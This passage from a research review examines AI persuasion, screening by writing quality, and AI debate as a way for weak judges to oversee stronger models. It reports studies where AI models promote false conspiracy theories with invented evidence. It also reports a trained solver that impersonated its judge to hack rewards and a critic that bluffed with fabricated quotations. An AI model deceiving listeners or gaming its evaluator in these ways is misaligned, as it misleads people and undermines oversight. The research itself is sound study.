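where σ² is the variance of expertise among senders, meaning how widely they differ, and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the signal. If the correlation is perfect, the loss is zero. If there is no correlation, the loss is σ², which is what she would get by ignoring the pitches and calling everyone average.

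The effect of AI on ρ depends mainly on the covariance between expertise and the boost. A positive covariance means that AI tends to help experts more, and a negative one means that it tends to help non-experts more. With *C* for the covariance, *B* for the variance of the boost and *N* for the variance of the noise, the correlation when AI is available is given by

ρ² = (σ² + C)² ÷ [σ² × (σ² + 2C + B + N)]

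Let σ² and *N* both be 1. Without AI, *C* and *B* are zero and the loss is 0.50. With AI, let *B* be 2. If the boost is unrelated to expertise (*C* = 0), the loss rises to 0.75, because the receiver cannot tell how much of a good pitch is the sender's own. If AI helps non-experts more (*C* = −0.5), the loss rises to 0.92. If AI helps experts much more (*C* = 1), it falls to 0.33, and the pitch is a better guide than it was without AI. With these values, AI reduces the loss only if *C* is above about 0.62, so it isn't enough for AI to help experts slightly more.

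In principle, a strongly negative covariance can also improve accuracy, since the receiver could then recognise experts by their worse pitches. Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice and find a positive covariance more realistic. They illustrate the positive case with an informal demonstration by the video journalist Cleo Abram. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. The generator improved both sets of pictures, but the artist's much more, because he could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history.

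To measure the effect, the economists ran experiments in spring and summer 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Some writers applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others pitched business ideas in retail or education. Each wrote for one field in which they had experience and one in which they had none, first unaided and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve the text. The evaluators, who had hired or invested in the relevant field, estimated the probability that each writer had experience in it. They knew which texts had involved ChatGPT.

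Access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4 to 9 per cent. It also raised the evaluators' ratings of the pitches by 4 to 6 per cent and made the pitches more alike in quality. On average, the evaluators gave authors a 45 per cent chance of being experienced whether or not ChatGPT was available, so they discounted the extra polish, but they could not do so correctly for each author. They also became willing to pay 6 to 9 per cent more for other evidence, such as a background check.

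The estimated covariance was slightly negative overall, at −0.012, and only weakly distinguishable from zero. Among writers from English-speaking countries it was −0.034, so ChatGPT helped the inexperienced more. Among writers from other countries it was +0.056, and screening errors fell. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with limited English who has worked in education for years still knows the industry's English terms and can use them to steer ChatGPT towards a good pitch, while an inexperienced writer with limited English knows fewer of those terms.

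These effects are modest, and the evidence for them is uneven. The average squared error hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, and the increase was statistically clear only in logarithms and in a separate measure of the evaluators' uncertainty. The improvement for writers from non-English-speaking countries was clear in the logarithm of the squared error but not in the evaluators' uncertainty. More importantly, the evaluators judged poorly even when the pitches were written without ChatGPT. Half the writers were experienced, so answering "50 per cent" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' own. The evaluators did give experienced writers somewhat higher probabilities, but the pitches contained little information for ChatGPT to remove. The experiments also used the 2023 version of ChatGPT and applications for fictional jobs.

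Cowgill and colleagues point out that AI companies can influence the covariance by building products that help weak candidates get past screeners or products that help strong candidates show what they know. An employer therefore has reason to ask which customers the developer of an applicant's writing tool is trying to please.

### How a pitch differs from a debate

The receiver in this model wants to know who is an expert, while a novice listening to two experts wants to know who is right. Even a perfect signal of expertise would not rule out an industry consultant with twenty years' experience who is defending a false claim. Applying the model to the novice's problem would mean replacing expertise with truth and finding out whether AI helps people who defend true claims more than people who defend false ones, which a covariance estimated from cover letters does not measure.

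Every applicant claims to be qualified, whether she is or not, so the claim itself is no evidence, and all the evidence has to come from the quality of her pitch. In a public dispute, by contrast, the side an AI system takes may be the most informative part of its performance, if the system reached its conclusion by its own inquiry.

A debate also has an opponent, unlike a cover letter, so a rival expert can point out that the AI has confused two statistical methods. If the AI has no reply, the audience can still learn something from its loss, though such losses are rare. How much this protects the audience depends on the rival. An equally able AI system would challenge the argument more effectively than a tired epidemiologist on live television.

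Finally, AI that improves everyone's arguments equally can destroy the information in a debate's result. In the model, a pitch has no maximum strength, so if AI improved every pitch by exactly the same amount, the receiver would subtract that amount and judge as accurately as before. But a debate records only who won, and nobody can win more than 100 per cent of the time. The human debater in the table wins 70 per cent of the time when right and 30 per cent when wrong. If AI help made both kinds of case strong enough to beat almost any human opponent, both figures would approach 100 per cent, and no viewer could recover the difference by subtracting.

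## Experiments on whether AI persuades as well for falsehood as for truth

An AI that beat every human debater would still be worth listening to if it was much more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. To test whether AI systems out-argue skilled people and whether the truth helps them do it, researchers have mostly had one person talk to one persuader and measured how far the person's opinion moved.

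### AI against debating champions and canvassers

Early comparisons used short written messages. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans political messages written by either GPT-4 or professional political consultants. Overall, GPT-4 was at least as persuasive as the consultants. It was more persuasive by about 4 points on a 100-point scale when arguing the false claim that US elections are rigged, but there was no clear difference when the messages argued that elections are not rigged. The consultants may simply have written weaker messages for the false side.

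Later studies let people talk to the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to rely on information.

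The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved listeners compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
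| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI faced skilled human persuaders. Only about the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants went on to face it. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters had also picked the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI still led on all ten issues, and none of the 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were exceeded the AI's average.

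Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. After this they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but they became only about 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before the coaching and 4.1 points behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average across three experiments.)

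Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. It had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When it was held to roughly their speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Even this result may overstate the AI's persuasiveness, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Per word, the AI was probably no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion. Experts debating on television all speak at similar speeds, but an AI in a chat window can write much faster than a person.

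In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months of the conversations. When 2,782 listeners rated the policies again in September 2026, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations. This is somewhat reassuring for a decision that is a year away, but a patient who has to decide about an operation next week would still be under nearly the full effect.

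### More claims, whether or not they are true

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can fit into a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or providing facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added less than half a point on average.

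The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Special training or prompting that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

The 2026 experiments suggest why listeners did not penalise this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. With the number of claims held constant, human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

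The 89 per cent figure describes group averages, so it is a poor guide to how a particular listener will react. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims by itself, because slowing the AI down shortened its messages too. They offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a given listener, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, listeners are relying on something close to Goldman's indirect argumentative justification.

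Listeners judged the content poorly. Their ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

However, these results concern the truth of the individual claims, not of the conclusion. A fact-checker can verify a statistic about housing, but not whether a government should adopt a housing policy. To find out whether an AI argues better for true conclusions, researchers need questions with right answers.

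### Quizzes with right answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question and paid them for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader tried to steer them towards whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding.

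| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude was better than humans at persuading people of both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong answers.

Whether Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the truth depends on the measure. The change in percentage points seems to favour falsehood, since Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. But people working alone got only about 30 answers in 100 wrong, so Claude could correct at most 30 and could spoil as many as 70. As a share of the answers it could change, Claude corrected about 41 per cent of those that would have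 been wrong and spoiled about 22 per cent of those that would have been right.

This apparent truth advantage is sizeable, but it may have come from what the quiz takers already knew rather than from the arguments. Most of them knew most of the answers, and it is hard to talk people out of something they know, such as the capital of Australia. A novice listening to two experts has no such knowledge to rely on.

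In a follow-up with a different model, DeepSeek v3, quiz takers' accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points when the model was truthful and fell by 17.5 when it was deceptive. Quiz takers working alone scored 75.3 per cent, so accuracy again had much more room to fall than to rise.

In a newer study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) put participants closer to the novice's position. They wrote 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, on which students scored 47 per cent, no better than guessing. Participants answered the questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser in the first two experiments was GPT-4.5.

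When participants were unsure of their own answer, GPT-4.5 was not detectably more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. In the first experiment it persuaded them 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment also found no advantage for the truth on such questions. But on the opening question, which was always one the participant felt nearly certain about, GPT-4.5 changed people's minds 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong.

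Jones and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of an answer know too little to notice what is wrong with an argument against it. If so, the truth advantage is weakest for the listeners who most need it. The comparison is imperfect, because the questions people felt sure about were different from the ones they felt unsure about and came earlier in the session. In a third experiment, the AI tried to talk participants out of even the correct answer they had been surest of, and succeeded in 42 per cent of conversations.

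The third experiment also gave some participants only a hint, a single message stating an answer without reasons. When participants got no feedback on their answers, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones, changing people's minds 25 per cent of the time compared with 32 per cent. In full conversations under the same conditions, the figures were 81 per cent for true answers and 48 per cent for false ones. The advantage of true answers in conversation therefore came at least partly from the exchange of reasons, not just from their sounding more plausible.

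A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were ordinary participants, not experts. On the final question, the humans persuaded their partners 65 per cent of the time when they were right and 33 per cent when they were wrong. GPT-5 persuaded its partners 78 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. These rates imply that a bystander who began at even odds should be 66 per cent confident in an answer after a human adviser persuades someone of it, but only 55 per cent after GPT-5 does. The figures rest on 263 decisions. The gap between GPT-5's two rates narrowly missed statistical significance, and the experiment can't establish that it was smaller than the humans' gap.

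Some of the human advisers may have revealed that they didn't believe what they were arguing. They had answered the same questions before being told which side to argue, and they succeeded only 26 per cent of the time when defending a false answer they had rejected, compared with 43 per cent when defending a false answer they had chosen. A novice gets some protection when human advocates argue badly for what they don't believe, but she can't count on that with an AI.

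### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

The quiz questions were mostly ones that nobody had strong feelings about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied a more contentious subject, conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name one they were unsure about and to rate how likely it was to be true on a 100-point scale. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so the AI that argued against the theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

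| Model | Rise in belief after arguing for the theory | Fall in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

The AI models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. For both versions of GPT-4o, the effects of arguing for and against the theories were too close to tell apart. Gemini was more persuasive against the theories, while Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive for them. Standard GPT-4o complied with the request to promote a theory in 97 per cent of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. In both GPT-4o experiments, people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said they learned more new information, than people who heard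 the case against it.

Some of the results do favour the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Debunking led more people to give the theory up, while promoting it more often produced a small shift, as if people had concluded that it might be true.

The truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to share. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After participants heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After they heard the case for it, the proportion who would share a supporting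 post rose by at most 9 points. Nobody published anything, but people seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately come to believe.

### Telling the AI to be accurate

Telling an AI to be accurate can also give truth an advantage. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The instruction reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23 to 6 per cent. Its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points.

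Part of the change came from GPT-4o not promoting the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about 64 per cent as effective as it had been without the instruction.

GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without any instruction to be accurate. Although its prompt allowed it to make up evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was asked to. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims in those conversations were false, and participants ended up believing the theory 14 points less than before. The share of false claims was 41 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 82 per cent for Grok 4 and 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers therefore partly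 decide how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on the truth, and a novice who watches one system argue cannot assume that the same facts would have limited another.

An argument can also mislead when its claims are accurate. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, Costello and colleagues found that arguing for the theory still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third. They compare this to paltering, or using true statements to mislead. An AI defending the idea that aircraft secretly spray the population could truthfully describe crop-dusting and cloud seeding but never explain how ordinary condensation trails form, and a novice who looked up each statement would find no errors.

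### What a label changes

If listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, knowing that they are dealing with an AI might still help them. The evidence on this conflicts. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (2024), Teigen, Madsen and colleagues gave 199 people in Britain arguments written by GPT-4 but labelled as coming from different sources. One argument recommended an invented stomach medicine to a character called Robert. Participants put Robert's likelihood of taking it at 77 out of 100 when the label named a doctor, 71 when it named an average citizen, and 56 when it said the argument was AI-generated. Describing the AI as trained on medical data barely raised the rating.

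*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment that gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and attributed the message to an expert AI, a human policy expert, or nobody. The messages moved participants' own opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Teigen and colleagues asked how a fictional person would react, and people may expect others to distrust an AI's advice more than they themselves do. The second study is better evidence of how a label affects the person who reads it.

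A recent experiment with a live chatbot also found that the label had no effect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. A chatbot that argued for a policy moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Participants could have learned little from the label, since 98 to 99 per cent of them in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

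A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The shift fell to 6.3 points, about half that of people who hadn't read the instructions. It was sensible to be less persuaded, because the instructions showed that the chatbot would have defended the policy whatever the facts were, but it still changed people's views. The experiment also can't show whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, since the policies had no right answers. A campaign with an excellent case might have lost just as much influence by being open about its aims. Readers also have to rely on the company to write such a disclosure honestly.

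### Are people being moved by evidence?

The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks the research on persuasive AI is good news. In *Language models are persuasive*, he points out that facts and evidence worked better than the techniques psychologists had suggested, and that tailoring a message to the listener added little. He says language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He expects them to persuade people of falsehoods only for a time, because people will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

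He is right about the method, but the listeners in these experiments responded to what looked like evidence. In the 2026 policy conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people were weighing evidence in the ordinary sense, the false claims should have persuaded them less, at least when they were easy to doubt.

Stafford himself discusses a more encouraging finding from the 2025 experiments. Models told to persuade regardless of the truth were no more persuasive than the others. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4o lost most of its ability to promote a theory once it had to be accurate. The difference may be due to the topics. Both sides of a dispute about taxes or housing have plenty of true material, so an advocate has little need to make things up, whereas someone arguing that the Moon landings were faked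 soon runs out of facts. If that is right, requiring accuracy protects listeners much more when the evidence is lopsided than when each side has many true statements to choose from.

His prediction about trust depends on people finding out that they have been misled. Jones and colleagues tested this by having an assistant argue for the wrong answer four times. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on this assistant much less than on one that had been right four times. When they didn't learn the answers, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them on the next question 89 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been right did so 90 per cent of the time.

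People who know some of the answers can sometimes learn to resist a misleading AI without feedback. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers declined by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers did not clearly change. Quiz takers who had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. But someone who never notices that the AI is wrong has no reason to trust it less. In the first conspiracy experiment, people's trust in AI rose after the conversation, and it rose more among those the AI had misled.

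### Hearing only one side

These experiments measured whether a speaker changed a listener's mind. They did not measure dialectical superiority, which requires an opponent, because there was no second speaker. The only person who could object was the listener, who often knew little about the subject. A novice watching Dr Roth and Dr Weiss might decide that Roth had answered everything and still keep her own opinion. She might also be persuaded by 37 claims that Weiss could have refuted if Weiss had been there.

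When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down in 2026, listeners rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. The volume of material therefore seems to affect how good a case sounds, as well as how much people change their minds. An equally fast opponent could produce just as much material for the other side.

Some participants in the conspiracy experiments did hear from a second AI. After the first AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told these participants that it had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory dropped by 19 points and ended nearly 6 points lower than before the first conversation. But the second AI had the full transcript of that conversation and the support of the researchers' warning, and the first AI had no chance to reply.

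## Setting two equally able AI systems against each other

A fairer contest would give two AI systems the same ability, the same information and the same chance to reply. A single AI's win was almost worthless as evidence because the AI could win nearly every time for either side. When two systems defend opposite answers, one of them has to lose. If *p* is the probability that the one defending the truth wins, a win has a likelihood ratio of

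p ÷ (1 − p)

At *p* = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the result is no evidence for either answer. At *p* = 0.6 it is 1.5, so a novice who started at even odds should be 60 per cent confident in the winner's answer. A debate between two brilliant debaters is no more informative than one between two poor debaters if the truth helps equally in both. Matching the two sides' ability therefore makes the result depend on how much the truth helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the truth helps at all.

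### Rivals who can hide facts but not invent them

Economists had asked a similar question about people. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined the common belief that a decision-maker will learn everything relevant if people with rival interests compete to influence her. In its model, the parties can withhold facts but can't lie, because she can verify whatever they tell her.

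Suppose a company has run ten trials of a drug and publishes only the six that went well. A reader who knows that there were ten trials and what the company wants can assume that the other four went badly. Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker this sophisticated and well informed may not need competition. The six trials would mislead a more trusting reader. But if a competitor has the same records and wants the drug to fail, it will publish the other four, and then even the trusting reader sees all ten results.

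Competition protects the trusting reader only under certain assumptions:

- The parties can withhold facts but can't get away with inventing them.
- Whoever would gain from revealing a fact knows it and can prove it.
- Whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.
- The reader understands what the facts mean for her decision once she has them.

The third assumption, which the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica single out when they restate the result, can fail even between fierce rivals. For example, two companies selling similar drugs may both keep quiet about a side effect the drugs share. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

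The first assumption usually doesn't hold for a novice listening to experts. If the reader can't check whether a trial took place, the company can invent four more favourable trials and its competitor six more unfavourable ones. She will then see ten on each side and learn nothing from the count.

### AI debate

In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI proposed a contest that might let a judge verify more than she could on her own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Their procedure has five steps:

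1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system told her the most true and useful things.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each of them only for winning.

A system would normally debate a copy of itself, which keeps the sides equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater might be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

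The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training should make both systems honest, because liars will lose. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. Harris's flat-Earther suggests the opposite, because he can improvise falsehoods more easily than a scientist can answer them. But in AI debate, a system loses if it abandons one argument for another, and its opponent needs to expose only one flaw, however many arguments the system has offered. An AI debater can therefore ignore nine arguments and win by refuting the tenth, whereas Goldman's novice judges the experts partly by which of them has left points unanswered.

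Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how a long dispute can shrink. Suppose one system, Alice, says there are 26 primes up to 100. The right number is 25, but the judge doesn't want to test a hundred numbers. Alice has to split her total between two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, says which half is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count, lower part | Alice's count, upper part | Part Bob disputes |
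|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 (1–50) | 11 (51–100) | Upper |
| 51–100 | 6 (51–75) | 5 (76–100) | Upper |
| 76–100 | 2 (76–88) | 3 (89–100) | Upper |
| 89–100 | 1 (89–94) | 2 (95–100) | Upper |
| 95–100 | 1 (95–97) | 1 (98–100) | Upper |
| 98–100 | 1 (98–99) | 0 (100) | Lower |
| 98–99 | 0 (98) | 1 (99) | Upper |

Alice is now committed to saying that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. The judge otherwise only had to check that each pair of counts added up. For a count up to a million, 20 splits would be enough. The debate has turned a claim that was esoteric for this judge into an exoteric one, but only because Bob could tell at every step which half was wrong.

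A judge who can make only quick checks can use a single adviser to settle questions whose answers come with a proof she can check quickly. Irving and colleagues prove that with two debaters she can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest one won 74 per cent of the time, or 89 per cent if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, so the experiment built in the first of Milgrom and Roberts's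 assumptions.

### People judging matched AI systems

Early experiments with language often gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the 2023 and 2024 results, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An opponent can quote the evidence that a single adviser leaves out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no hidden text, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone.

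Two later experiments with human judges come closer to the novice's situation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had two copies of GPT-4o argue about factual claims concerning COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks filter air less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. All the judges could question the debaters, who had reference sources to cite. In the second experiment, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about little-known technologies, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Both experiments also tested a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either a right or a wrong answer.

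| Subject | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both cases and the single adviser did not. In the COVID-19 experiment, the judge ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. A bystander who started at even odds should therefore be only 57 per cent confident in an answer that the judge accepted from the adviser. Judges with mainstream views were especially vulnerable, switching from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions with the single adviser, compared with 9 per cent with debate.

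The gains from debate are smaller than the final accuracies suggest. The COVID-19 judges were right 63 per cent of the time before hearing any arguments, so their verdicts partly reflect what they already knew. They were also overconfident. The average squared gap between their confidence and the truth was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. A judge who always said "50 per cent" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges who heard a single adviser and only slightly worse than those who heard a debate.

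In the technology experiment, the judges who saw a debate happened to start below chance, so they had more room to improve. Each group had only about a hundred judges, so an accuracy of 58 per cent is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also asked another group about a point related to the one debated, and 58 per cent answered correctly (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67).

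Taking account of judges' confidence and pooling their verdicts helped somewhat. Among judges who said they were at least 75 per cent sure after a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all the judges in that analysis. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

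These comparisons put the single adviser at a disadvantage, because someone else picks the side it argues. A novice has little reason to stage a debate that leaves her 58 or 70 per cent accurate if she can ask a more accurate AI system for its own answer. *Confirmation bias* tested 192 people who knew that the model advising them was usually right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which helped on the questions the model got wrong but gave no advantage overall. Hearing both sides is therefore most useful when someone else may have chosen the AI's side, or when the AI is likely to be wrong.

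### What a critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which one AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second says whether it agrees. A weaker AI then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an assigned answer. The paper compares this setup with one in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

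The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less after hearing the critic, and treated the objection as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition would also apply to a television audience.

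Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first objection, for example that the program gave the wrong output on a particular input. This counts against dialectical superiority as a cue, because a specific claim that the judge could test was what helped, rather than the pattern of replies.

A judge who can't test such claims may need the opponent's reply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematical problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

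When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct. They then weakened the judge so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the reply was full of capital letters and accusations.

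The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic too little room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless rules restrain them. Two equally able systems that can write without limit are still evenly matched, but the judge may be responding to how much they say, as listeners in the political conversations seemed to.

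### Errors that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range to dispute. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates where people argued about physics questions and the honest side didn't know where the error was.

They had already found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. To prevent evasion, they made debaters set out separate claims and continue with one of them. To deal with ambiguity, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and because the copy has no record of the debate since then, it can't adjust its answer to suit later arguments.

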